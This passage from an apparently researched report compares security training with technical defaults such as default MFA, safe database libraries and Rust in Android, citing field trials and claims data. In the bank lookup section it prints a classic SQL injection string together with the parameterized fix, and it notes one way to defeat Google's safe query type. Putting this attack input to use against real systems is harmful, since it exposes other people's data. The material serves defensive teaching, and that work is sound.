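| GitHub | About 16.5% of active users | Compulsory for selected contributors | Nearly 95% of those required | Not reported |

The changes clearly increased uptake. The groups before and after aren't the same, because new organisations are probably smaller and simpler than the average Microsoft customer, and GitHub began with the contributors whose accounts mattered most. But these differences can't plausibly explain most of a jump from below 20% to above 90%.

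Some of the company figures need careful interpretation. Microsoft's 94% comes from an undated page and covers customers on free plans. GitHub calls its 95% an "opt-in rate", but it measures compliance with a requirement. GitHub also reports a 54% relative increase in two-factor use among all active contributors, which could mean a rise from 16.5% to only 25.4%.

MFA adoption was also rising for other reasons. Meyer and colleagues mention that it grew by over 400% at Microsoft between 2019 and 2022, and ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day as threat actors collaborate* puts it at 41% of enterprise customers in 2024. Defaults probably contributed to this growth, but those totals can't show how much.

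### Fewer compromises, by an uncertain amount

The evidence that the new settings reduced compromises is weaker. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that more than 30 million organisations used security defaults by May 2022 and experienced 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. This comparison could understate the effect, because the overall group included the organisations with security defaults and others with even stricter rules. It could also overstate the effect, because that group included older and larger organisations with more accounts to attack. Besides adding MFA, the new settings blocked old login methods, and Microsoft had found earlier that blocking those methods was by itself associated with a 67% lower risk.

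Google's 50% figure is even harder to interpret, because it's unclear who the enrolled users were compared with. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) describes a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users", which sounds like a comparison with their own past, but 9to5Google (2022) quotes Google as comparing them with people who weren't enrolled. If so, selection is a problem. Google enrolled accounts that already had suitable backup methods in place (Mardini and Kim, 2021, *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*), and people who have added a recovery phone may be safer to begin with.

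The same selection also helps explain why the reduction wasn't closer to 99%. Google was already sending challenges to suspicious logins, and accounts with a phone on file got the strongest ones. The automatically enrolled accounts were therefore already fairly well protected, whereas many of the business accounts without MFA in the Microsoft study probably had little besides a password.

A rough calculation separates the value of the technology from the value of the default. Suppose attackers try 1,000 stolen passwords, each belonging to a different person. The challenges stop as many phishers as they did at Google, and the coverage figures are Microsoft's:

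- Texted codes, 9% coverage: 90 × 0.96 ≈ 86 attacks stopped
- Phone prompts, 9% coverage: 90 × 0.99 ≈ 89 stopped
- Texted codes, 94% coverage: 940 × 0.96 ≈ 902 stopped
- Phone prompts, 94% coverage: 940 × 0.99 ≈ 931 stopped

When few users are covered, better technology saves three more accounts, while a better default for the weaker technology saves more than 800. These numbers come from different populations, so they are only illustrative, but improving the default would still come first even if any of them were far off. Once nearly everyone is covered, the choice of method becomes important, because most of the remaining losses among covered users come from attacks that their method can't stop.

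### Why people keep defaults

The simplest explanation is that changing security settings takes effort. Weinert describes customers who want working email as quickly as possible and won't look at the security settings until they've been hacked. Many organisations have no IT staff. When Microsoft extended security defaults to existing customers in 2022, administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. If they did nothing, the protections would now turn on instead of staying off.

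Effort alone can't explain why organizations leave MFA on when it is the default, because keeping it on also takes work. Every employee has to register a phone and respond to occasional challenges, and an administrator could save them the trouble by switching MFA off. Inertia probably helps, since people tend to keep the settings they already have. A default also looks like advice. A small business owner may reasonably assume that Microsoft knows more about account security and chose the setting for a reason.

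Studies of other kinds of decisions support these explanations. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.68. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 77%. The effects varied widely, and defaults backfired in two studies. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

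The true average is probably smaller, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, meaning changes in how a choice is presented, and found an average effect of 0.43. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for publication bias, the average fell to 0.04. That average covers many techniques besides defaults, including reminders and information labels, and the results still varied widely after the correction. The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust 0.68 as a forecast, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect.

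Even the uncorrected estimate, an effect of 0.68, would raise uptake only from 9% to about 25%, much less than Microsoft achieved. The main reason for the difference is that security defaults give a choice only to the administrator. Employees must register, so an administrator who leaves the setting alone can commit the whole company. A default that each employee could dismiss might raise uptake far less. In 2025 Microsoft began making passkeys the default way to sign in, wherever possible, as part of a new sign-in design for more than 1 billion users. If it published how many of them kept using passkeys when a password was still available, the figures would better show how strong a default is when people can easily ignore it.

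## Comparing training and technical controls by compromises prevented

The trials of training mostly counted clicks, while the login studies counted accounts that attackers broke into. A fair comparison needs one scale for both, such as the number of compromised accounts:

compromised accounts = messages sent × share that pass the filter × share of recipients who give up credentials × share of stolen credentials that work

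### A worked example

Suppose a company receives 100,000 phishing messages a year, each addressed to one employee. The filter misses 5% of them, 3% of the employees who receive one give up a password, and 80% of the stolen passwords open an account, because the company has no MFA:

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.80 = 120 compromised accounts

The 3% comes from *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, in which university staff submitted credentials 2.99% of the time in simulations that measured this. The other inputs are invented. Changing one factor at a time gives:

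| Change | Factor that changes | Compromised accounts | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Give up credentials: 3% to 2.64% | 106 | 14 |
| Warnings | Give up credentials: 3% to 1.5% | 60 | 60 |
| Stricter filter | Pass the filter: 5% to 1% | 24 | 96 |
| Optional MFA, 9% of staff covered | Credentials that work: 80% to 73.5% | 110 | 10 |
| MFA by default, 94% covered | Credentials that work: 80% to 12.3% | 18 | 102 |

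The training row assumes that lessons reduce password submissions by about 12%, the same proportion by which they reduced clicks at UC San Diego Health. The warning row assumes that warnings halve submissions, to allow for phishing messages that the filter doesn't flag. The MFA rows assume that a second factor stops 90% of logins with a phished password, close to what Google's system achieved, and use Microsoft's figures for coverage.

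Because the factors multiply, a 12% cut in any of them reduces the total by 12%. Technical controls do better than training here only because they make bigger cuts. Optional MFA is an exception, since it covers only 9% of staff and so prevents fewer compromises than training.

Default MFA would still prevent more compromises than training under much more pessimistic assumptions. If attackers relayed so many logins that MFA stopped only half of their attempts, it would still prevent 56 compromises. It would do worse than training only if it stopped fewer than 13%.

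The value of each measure also depends on what is already in place. Once MFA is on by default, the same training prevents about two compromises a year instead of 14, so training is worth most to organisations with weak logins.

The filter row is probably too optimistic. The messages that get past a strict filter may be the most convincing ones, and attackers can respond to a better filter by sending more messages.

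### When one victim is enough

An attacker who only wants a foothold in a company needs just one employee to fail. If 50 employees receive a message and each has the same chance p of clicking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰:

- At a 10% failure rate: 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%
- At an 8.3% failure rate: 1 − 0.917⁵⁰ ≈ 98.7%

These rates differ by 1.7 percentage points, the average benefit that Ho and colleagues measured. The company would need a failure rate of about 1.4% to reduce the attacker's chance to 50%.

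If the attacker needs a working password and 3% of recipients reveal theirs, the chance of at least one victim is 78%. Training lowers it to 74%, and a login control that covers everyone and stops 90% of stolen passwords from working lowers it to 14%.

The small fall in clicking matters more when each additional victim adds to the harm, as in a hospital where every hijacked mailbox exposes another set of patient records. Among 50 recipients, the expected number of clicks falls from 5 to 4.15, a 17% reduction. The fall also matters more when the attacker has few targets. With five recipients in a finance department, the chance of at least one click drops from 41% to 35%.

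The independence assumption hides differences between employees, but these have little effect on this result. If 10 of the 50 employees click on 30% of messages and the other 40 click on 5%, the average click rate is still 10% and the chance of at least one click is 99.6%.

A bigger problem is that all 50 employees receive the same message. With the weakest lure at UC San Diego Health, which fooled 1.8% of recipients, the chance of at least one click among 50 people is 60%. With the strongest, which fooled 30.8%, it is almost 100%. Using an average failure rate therefore overstates the attacker's chance of success with a single message of unknown quality. It also understates how much training can help against a weak message, since lowering the failure rate from 1.8% to 1.5% would reduce the chance of at least one click from 60% to 53%.

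Recipients also affect one another, since a quick report from one of them can protect the rest.

### From clicks to account takeovers

The weakest step in the worked example is assuming that password submissions fall in proportion to clicks, because the number of clicks is a poor guide to the number of stolen passwords. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, the click rate was 12.47%, about four times the rate of credential submission, although the two figures cover different sets of campaigns. In the 2021 trial by Lain and colleagues, by contrast, almost three-quarters of clicks led to a dangerous action.

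This uncertainty changes the size of the problem, but it changes the ranking only if training affects what people do after they click, which it might. In the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, a training page reduced repeated password submissions but not clicks, though that result was based on about ten people. If training halved password submissions, it would prevent 60 compromises in the example, as many as the warnings but far fewer than default MFA.

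Ho and colleagues think technical measures would probably be a better investment than training. They mention hardware MFA and password managers, which can fill in a password only on the correct site. This is a reasonable judgement, but their trial didn't test any login control.

The evidence for training's small effect is fairly trustworthy because it comes from random assignment, while the evidence for MFA's large effect comes from companies observing their own customers. In Microsoft's comparison, accounts without MFA were compromised about 127 times as often as accounts with it. Even if careful users and well-run companies accounted for a tenfold difference, MFA would still have reduced the risk by 92%. Many of the attacks Microsoft sees are password guesses rather than phishing, so the worked example uses Google's lower figure. Whether login controls stop 90% or 99% of these attacks is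 uncertain, but bias alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between either figure and 12%.

### What happens to whole firms

Surveys and insurance claims record real incidents, so in principle researchers can use them to compare training and login controls by the same outcome. But firms often buy protection after an attack, and attackers prefer more valuable targets. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* how simple correlations can link more security spending, and even installing updates, with more compromises. Security looks useful once researchers account for each firm's exposure and the number of threats it faces.

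Gandal, Moore and colleagues ran into this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which uses survey data from 993 Israeli firms. At first, firms with more precautions appeared more likely to have had an incident. The researchers then used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a firm's incidents only by changing how many precautions it takes. Their variable was whether the firm had fully implemented a government security directive from 2017, well before the incidents in the survey.

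Firms that had fully implemented the directive used an average of 15.8 of 20 precautions, and 42% of them had to deal with an attack in the past year. Other firms used an average of 14.7, and 49% had to deal with an attack. After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, Gandal and colleagues estimated that six basic precautions, including two-factor authentication, would cut the chance of an incident at the riskiest large firms from 80% to 42%.

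The method attributes the whole difference in incidents to the precautions, but seven points is a large difference for about one extra precaution. Firms that follow a 140-page government document may also be more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, which would exaggerate the effect. The study also counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones. It draws no conclusions about individual precautions, so it can't be used to rank training against MFA.

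*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of security controls and real incidents, 11 from industry and seven from academia. The most effective measures were reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach and installing security updates quickly. MFA worked very well for individual accounts but much less well for whole organisations. Few of the studies were designed to test cause and effect, and none was a randomised trial.

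The weak result for organisations comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of insurance claims and reports of incidents that might lead to one. For each control, Marsh divided the probability of a claim or report at firms without it by the probability at firms with it:

| Control | Ratio |
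|---|---|
| Automatically enforced secure settings | 5.58 |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 |
| Opening attachments in a sandbox before delivery | 1.56 |
| MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| MFA for all administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| MFA for the most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three MFA measures together | 1.44 |

On these figures, phishing simulations did better than both the mail filter and MFA. But Marsh looked at each control in isolation, and a firm that lacked one may have lacked several others. The 5.58 figure also depends on the very few firms that didn't enforce secure settings, since 96% already did.

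Verizon's breach data suggest that the ratio of 1.76 for phishing simulations is too high to be due to the simulations alone. Attackers got in through phishing or credential abuse in 29% of breaches. A firm that prevented all of these would still have 71% as many breaches as before, a ratio of 1 / 0.71 ≈ 1.41. A yearly phishing simulation can hardly do better than that. Marsh's claims come from 2020 and 2021 and include a different mix of incidents, so 1.41 isn't a strict ceiling. But much of the 1.76 probably reflects other shortcomings at the 11% of firms that ran no simulations.

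The same arithmetic helps explain why MFA looks so much weaker at the firm level. If MFA stopped 90% of those phishing and credential attacks and nothing else, the ratio would be only about 1.35. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. Both may be true, but even perfect MFA wouldn't stop an attacker from exploiting an unpatched server.

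Woods and Seymour also give an example of confounding. In one industry study, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help a company restore its files, so companies with MFA probably paid less often because they were better prepared in general.

More recent claims data have the same weakness. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranks awareness training and phishing tests fourth among the controls associated with fewer breach claims. Incident response planning ranks fifth, although it is mainly meant for dealing with breaches after they happen. Marsh credits the planning with encouraging better security elsewhere, but well-run firms may simply adopt more controls of every kind.

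Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) puts MFA adoption among the firms in the same study at 90% to 100%. So few firms lack MFA that claims data can no longer show much about the value of having it. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds. For training, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that realistic simulations and up-to-date content were more closely linked to good outcomes than the number of sessions.

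Marsh is an insurance broker that also advises clients on cyber risk, so it benefits when companies act on its rankings. Woods and Seymour both list the cyber insurer Coalition as an affiliation, although their article declares no potential conflict of interest. They point out that their evidence favours routine maintenance over products someone could sell, which is somewhat reassuring. An insurer also has good reason to find out what works, because it pays the claims.

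### Payment scams and phone calls

Defenders of training can reply that counting compromised accounts leaves out much of what training is for. An employee who pays a fake invoice, or believes a caller who claims to be the finance director, may never enter a password on a fake page, and MFA can't stop her from making the payment.

Insurance claims suggest that such payments are a large part of the problem. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives Coalition's figures for 2025, covering more than 100,000 policyholders. For every 1,000 policyholders, they imply annual losses of roughly:

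- Business email compromise: 4.7 claims × $27,000 ≈ $127,000
- Funds transfer fraud: 4.2 claims × $141,000 ≈ $592,000

Transfer fraud led to slightly fewer claims but cost nearly five times as much. A comparison that counts every compromised account equally would not reflect that difference in cost.

Login controls can still prevent some of the fraud. In 52% of transfer fraud cases, attackers first compromised an email account, then used the mailbox to intercept transactions, change payment details or find banking credentials. However, Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports no confirmed email compromise in 39% of cases. Training has limits here too, because in 20% of cases criminals sent false instructions directly to the bank, so no employee had a chance to notice.

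Training may therefore be more useful than the formula suggests, but none of the large field trials tested whether it stops people from paying a fake invoice or believing a fraudulent caller. A lesson about suspicious links may not help someone spot a plausible but fake request from a supplier. Woods and Seymour add that none of the controls in their review would stop an attacker from imitating a company's leaders with AI-generated audio or video.

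Procedural controls can also stop payment scams, even when the employee who receives the request is fooled. For example, a company can require a second employee to call the supplier on a number already on file before approving any change of bank details. But this delays every genuine change.

Teaching employees to report a fraudulent payment immediately might be more useful than teaching them to spot every scam, though nobody has tested this in a large trial. Coalition says that the first 48 hours often determine whether a victim gets the money back, and it recovered funds in 32% of the transfer fraud cases reported to it.

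### Why nobody has run the decisive trial

The best test would randomly assign some employees to training and others to a stronger login, then count compromised accounts in each group. No large trial has done this, partly because of the number of people it would need. Suppose 1% of accounts would otherwise be compromised during the study, about the rate for accounts without MFA in Microsoft's data. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group would need roughly:

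- 1,100 people, for a login control that cuts compromises by 90%
- 100,000 people, for training that cuts them by 12%

Few employers have enough staff to detect the effect of training on an outcome as rare as a compromise, so researchers count clicks, which are far more common. In *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), three experts discuss why many phishing programmes fail to change behaviour and why meaningful measures of effectiveness matter.

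Withholding MFA from employees would also be hard to justify. But a company introducing security keys can rarely give them to everyone on the same day, so it could randomise the order in which people receive them and count compromises among those still waiting. If several large employers did this together and also randomised training, they could find out whether training prevents any further compromises among people who already have a key.

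## Teaching software developers versus giving them safer tools

A software developer who stores passwords badly endangers every user of the program, not just the one account that an office worker endangers by giving away her password. Developers also resemble AI practitioners more than hospital staff do, because they understand the technology and choose many of their own tools. If teaching works better on people with technical knowledge, the effect should be visible in developers' code.

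### Storing passwords when nobody mentions security

A well-designed program runs each password through a hash function and stores the resulting string, which is very hard to turn back into the password. It adds a random value called a salt to each password before hashing, so that two people with the same password end up with different strings. Good methods repeat the calculation many times to slow down a thief who steals the database and starts guessing passwords.

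*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina et al., 2017) asked 20 computer science students in Bonn to write the registration code for a social network. The students had a full day and could look up anything online. Ten used Spring, a Java framework with a built-in tool for storing passwords securely, and ten used JSF, which has no such tool. The researchers told half of each group to store the passwords securely and the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. They scored each solution out of 7 and counted 6 or more as secure.

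| Group | Hashed the passwords at all | Stored them securely |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, asked for security | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| JSF, asked for security | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring, not asked | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| JSF, not asked | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Spring's tool didn't help students who never thought to look for it. It seems to have helped those who were asked for security, though the difference between three out of five and one out of five could easily be chance. A second study with 20 more students supports the pattern. Across both studies, none of the 20 students who weren't asked for security provided it, while 12 of the 20 who were asked provided some. Among those 12, all but one of the Spring users scored 6, while the JSF users scored from 2 to 6.

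Knowledge was a poor predictor of who wrote secure code. In the 2017 interviews, all five Spring students who hadn't been asked for security showed a good understanding of hashing but had stored the passwords as plain text. One student who could explain neither hashing nor salting scored 6 because he had used Spring's tool. In a pilot, some students had the skill and needed only a reminder. After finishing the task, they read a survey question about secure password storage and went back to add it to their code.

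This looks a lot like the phishing results, in which employees knew the rules but weren't thinking about them when the message arrived. But asking for security is different from teaching it. The request came with the task, from the person who had set it, so unlike a course taken six months earlier, it was both a reminder and a requirement.

### The same task for paying clients

Students in a laboratory know that no real user will suffer from their mistakes. Of the 28 students who didn't store passwords securely in the two studies, 15 said they would have stored them securely for a real employer.

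In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this excuse by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance developers online. They paid each freelancer €100 or €200 to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site using the Java framework JSF. They randomly gave each one a task description that either asked for secure password storage or didn't mention it. They excluded one freelancer who suspected a study from the statistics.

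In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers who had been asked for security provided some, compared with 4 of the 21 who hadn't been asked. The difference is statistically significant, but these counts include solutions that used outdated hash functions with no salt. If we count only solutions that scored 6 or more, as the 2017 study did, the figures are 5 of 21 and 2 of 21, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked for security, more freelancers tried to provide it, but many of them didn't know how to do it well.

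Some of their mistakes were basic. Eight freelancers used Base64, which only re-encodes text and which anyone can reverse in a second. One said it was "very tough to decrypt". Another stored passwords in plain text. When the researchers asked for a secure version, this freelancer called the job "a piece of cake" and added an outdated, unsalted hash within ten minutes. Years of Java experience made no significant difference to the scores, though the study was too small to detect anything but large effects.

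Freelancers may also have treated security as extra work. When the job description didn't mention security, 12 of 18 accepted the job for €100. When it did, 11 of 31 accepted it for €100 and 14 of 20 for €200. So a client who doesn't ask for security, or doesn't pay for it, may not get it, even from a developer who knows how to provide it.

The freelancers' descriptions of their own behavior were also unreliable. Thirty of them said they would store passwords securely without being told, but 14 of those 30 had just submitted insecure code. Course evaluations that ask developers what they now do are likely to have the same problem.

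### Libraries that are easier to use correctly

If developers don't know how to do a job well, a better library can make the difficult choices for them. Acar and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, tested this with 256 Python developers recruited from GitHub. Each developer attempted common encryption tasks with one of five libraries, some of which the designers had deliberately simplified. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which a program uses a library.)

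Simpler libraries improved security by leaving developers fewer chances to choose an unsafe setting. Developers still struggled with them when the documentation was poor, the examples were missing or the library didn't cover a related task such as storing the key. In about a fifth of the solutions that worked, the developer wrongly believed the code was secure.

The experiment compared libraries with one another, so it can't show whether a good library improves security more than a good course. It does show that a tool's designers also have to teach, because developers learn to use a library from its documentation and examples. In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, developers who had to rely on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those given other sources.

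It also matters whether the safe option applies automatically. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an analysis of programs that nine professional teams wrote in a 30-hour contest. Automatic security features were good at preventing vulnerabilities. Many of the frameworks also supported secure password storage, but the teams had to choose to use it, and they didn't. Nine teams is a very small sample, but the result matches what happened with Spring's tool and with MFA when Microsoft left it optional.

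None of the frameworks that Naiakshina and colleagues examined stored passwords securely by default. The researchers suspect this is because a framework can't easily stop a developer from saving any text she likes. Other mistakes are easier for a framework to prevent.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

Professional bodies also try to influence developers through written principles, which are closer to much of the guidance that AI practitioners receive. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, publishes a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions and asked what they would do. Only some participants reviewed the ACM code beforehand.

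The code made no significant difference to their answers. Murphy-Hill said in a 2018 statement from NC State, the team's university, that they had been "unable to find any effect".

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. If the researchers split the 168 participants evenly, a comparison on one scenario would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.43 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also measured what people said they would do after one brief look at the code of ethics. The result might be different at a company that uses the code in reviews and promotions, or after a semester-long ethics course.

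It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research, reports that participants who had heard a news story about a similar case were less likely to say they would behave unethically. A vivid example may teach better than a principle. But the sample was very small, and the researchers didn't assign participants to hear the stories, so those who had heard one may already have cared more about ethics.

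### How a library can rule out an injection bug

Suppose a bank's website lets a customer look up an account by name. The program builds a query for the database in the language SQL by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the customer types Maria, this works. But if an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database receives:

```
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
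```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, so the attacker sees every balance. This is SQL injection, in which the database treats a visitor's input as part of the command.

The remedy is well known. The developer writes a question mark where the name should go and sends the name separately, so that the database treats it only as data:

```
"SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?"
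```

A course can teach this in five minutes, but it's hard to do every time in a program with thousands of queries and dozens of developers. The text of a query may pass through several functions before it reaches the database, and a developer working on one of them may not know that another part of the program has added something a visitor typed. In *Safe Coding*, an account of how Google prevents such bugs, Kern (2025) argues that it's unrealistic to expect people to reason correctly about a whole large program whenever they write a line of it.

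Google changed the library instead. Its database function no longer accepts ordinary text. It accepts only a special type called TrustedSqlString, and developers can build one only from pieces of text that are written into the program itself. A name that a visitor types while the program is running can't become part of it. This changes what happens when a developer makes the old mistake:

1. She joins the visitor's input to the query, as in the first example.
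2. The result is ordinary text, so the database function won't accept it.
3. The program fails to compile, and she can't run it until she fixes the query.
4. The only convenient fix is to use a question mark and send the input separately, which is also the secure one.

With Google's safer tools, a developer doesn't need to know what SQL injection is. When code fails one of the company's checks, the error message also points to the safe alternative. Kern considers this better guidance than compulsory training at a fixed time, because it appears when the developer needs it and she can't forget it.

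This rule is stricter than a default, in the sense used for MFA, because a developer at Google can't switch it off herself and has to ask a team of experts to approve an exception.

### Google's record with safe libraries

Google built similar protection against cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a malicious script to run in another visitor's browser, for example by hiding it in a comment. Its page templates automatically convert visitors' input into harmless text. Kern wrote in *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014) that XSS has a simple cause and a simple fix, but is surprisingly hard to prevent in large projects.

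According to Kern, hundreds of complex web applications built on these frameworks now together average less than one XSS report a year. Around ten years earlier, a single large application such as Gmail had tens. The hundreds of applications that use the safe database library have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade.

Google is reporting on its own work, and it had no control group. The figures also count only reported bugs, so they may miss some. But Google pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, so an easy XSS bug in one of its products probably wouldn't go unreported for long. Better engineers or more careful reviews could explain part of the improvement, but they could hardly explain a fall from tens of bugs per application to less than one across hundreds of applications. Code that contains the bug normally won't compile, which explains why the bug should disappear.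 Vendors' figures for phishing training don't have a mechanism like that behind them.

Developers sometimes publish code with a password or access key still in it, and criminals search public code for such secrets. In 2024 GitHub began scanning new code before it reaches public projects and, by default, blocking it if the scanner recognises a secret. The developer can then remove the secret or override the block, whereas the two-factor login that GitHub requires of selected contributors is compulsory. The scanner works mainly by recognising the formats of particular keys, so an ordinary password in a settings file may still get through.

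### Android's move to Rust

Many of the most serious vulnerabilities come from mistakes in handling memory. A program may read past the end of a list, for example, or use memory after releasing it, and an attacker can sometimes exploit this to take control of the device. In the older languages C and C++, developers must avoid such mistakes themselves. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, prevents most of them, either because the compiler rejects the code or because the program stops before it reads outside a list.

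Around 2019, Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Memory-safety bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% in 2025, based on nearly complete figures for the year. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall only because other bugs became more common.

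Most of Android's code was still in C and C++ during this decline. The team didn't need to rewrite it, because new code tends to contain the most undiscovered bugs, while people gradually find and fix the bugs in old code. Other organisations with a lot of old software can also benefit within a few years from adopting a safer default for new work.

Vander Stoep also compares the number of bugs in each language:

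- Rust: 1 potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines, or 0.2 per million
- C and C++: about 1,000 per million lines, historically

He describes this as a reduction of more than 1,000 times. A rate based on one bug is very uncertain, but the usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one only goes up to about 5.6. Even 5.6 bugs would mean only 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times fewer than in C and C++. The comparison may still overstate Rust's advantage, because researchers have had many more years to find bugs in the older code. The true ratio could therefore be much smaller than 1,000, though it is hard to see how the extra years could account for most of the gap.

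Android adopted other protections over the same period, so the fall in vulnerabilities can't be attributed to Rust alone. One of these protections, a memory manager called Scudo, would have prevented attackers from exploiting the single Rust bug, which the team fixed before any public release.

The switch doesn't seem to have slowed the developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often. The comparison covers changes of similar size, and many of the developers work in both languages. But teams choose which parts to write in Rust, and they may choose newer, tidier ones. The figures also leave out the time it takes to learn the language.

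Google is still extending the approach. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company announced a Rust component that reads internet address-lookup messages in the Pixel 10's modem.

### What training can still do

Nobody appears to have run a large trial that randomly assigns working developers to a secure-coding course and then counts the vulnerabilities in their code over the following year. We therefore can't estimate the effect of such courses the way Ho and colleagues did for phishing lessons. The evidence above shows that knowledge often goes unused, but it doesn't show that teaching is useless.

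Some results suggest that expertise helps. Naiakshina and colleagues cite a study of 307 GitHub users in which more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. That finding concerns experience rather than training, and the freelancers in their own study showed no such effect, but the larger study was much more likely to detect one. The Android team's reviews of Rust code became noticeably faster between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise was the reason.

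Teaching may work best when it comes from the tool itself. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono et al., 2018) reports a controlled experiment with 53 GitHub users, in which a cryptographic library displayed security advice when developers used it unsafely. Of those who received the warning and advice, 73% improved their insecure code. That is a much better response than most phishing lessons get, perhaps because the advice concerned a problem the developer had just created and could fix immediately. The study was small, though, and developers could learn to ignore a tool that often gives false warnings, just as frequent banners lose their effect on email readers.

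Safe tools also depend on people who understand the danger in detail. Someone at Google had to know all the variations of SQL injection to design a type that rules it out. Kern writes that designing such libraries is difficult and often takes deep expertise, but that a small team can maintain them for thousands of developers. A company with 5,000 developers may therefore get more from training ten of them as experts who build the libraries than from giving all 5,000 an annual course.

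The remaining developers still need to learn some things, such as when to ask the experts for help. The students in Bonn might have stored passwords safely if the task had required it or a colleague had mentioned it, and several expected a supervisor at a real company to mention it.

### Migration, exceptions and the bugs that remain

Moving old code to a safer library takes time. Samuel and Saxena, who helped to develop automatic protection against XSS, report that one group moved 1,035 page templates to it within weeks, without stopping other work. Templates took 3% to 10% longer to run with the protection. The extra work and slowdown were modest, but the new system was designed to work with existing templates. Rewriting millions of lines of C++ in another language would take far more work, which is why Android started with new code.

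Google can spread the cost of a security team over hundreds of applications, but a smaller organisation may have only two. It can use free libraries and languages that others have built, but then its safety depends on their choices.

Every safe tool also needs a way to bypass its protections. An operating system has to communicate directly with hardware, which Rust's normal rules don't allow, so developers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for its safety. About 4% of the Rust code in Android is marked this way, and the Android team's one near miss was a bug in unsafe code. In response, the team is preparing new training on how to write it. This seems a sensible use of training because it focuses on the small part of the code where safety still depends on the developer's care.

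Exceptions can undermine the whole system if they are too easy to get, but developers will look for ways around the rule if they are too hard to get. Kern thinks safe libraries should cover almost everything developers need, so that requests for exceptions stay rare enough for experts to review. A determined developer could still defeat TrustedSqlString, for instance by rebuilding a visitor's input one letter at a time from letters written into the program, so it would not stop someone who wanted to let an attacker in. Kern says such workarounds haven't been a significant problem at Google, where the aim is to protect well-meaning people from accidents.

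No such library can prevent every bug. If the bank's program doesn't check whether a customer owns the account she asks about, it will show her a stranger's balance through a safe query. The library can't prevent this because it has no way to determine who is allowed to see which account.

Android's figures suggest how much this matters. If the counts and the percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, they imply:

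- 2019: 223 / 0.76 ≈ 293 vulnerabilities, about 70 of them unrelated to memory safety
- 2024: at most 50 / 0.24 ≈ 208 vulnerabilities, up to 158 of them unrelated to memory safety

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than three-quarters, but its total vulnerabilities fell by only about 30%, because other kinds roughly doubled. Those may have increased because Android grew, or because researchers turned to them once the easy memory bugs ran out. The memory bugs were often more dangerous, so the risk to users probably fell by more than 30%. But most of Android's remaining vulnerabilities are of kinds that a memory-safe language doesn't prevent.

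## Defaults and guidance in AI development tools

AI practitioners write ordinary software, so they have to deal with injection bugs and memory errors. They also face risks that most programmers don't. For instance, they load models trained by strangers, and some let an AI agent run commands on their computers. Experts have recommended ways to reduce these risks, and in some cases a popular tool now applies one by default.

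Most of the evidence on what happened next comes from researchers' counts of files and documents on public websites and from companies' reports on their own products. In the one experiment below with human participants, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared people against an automatic check but did not compare trained people with untrained ones.

### How loading a model can run hidden code

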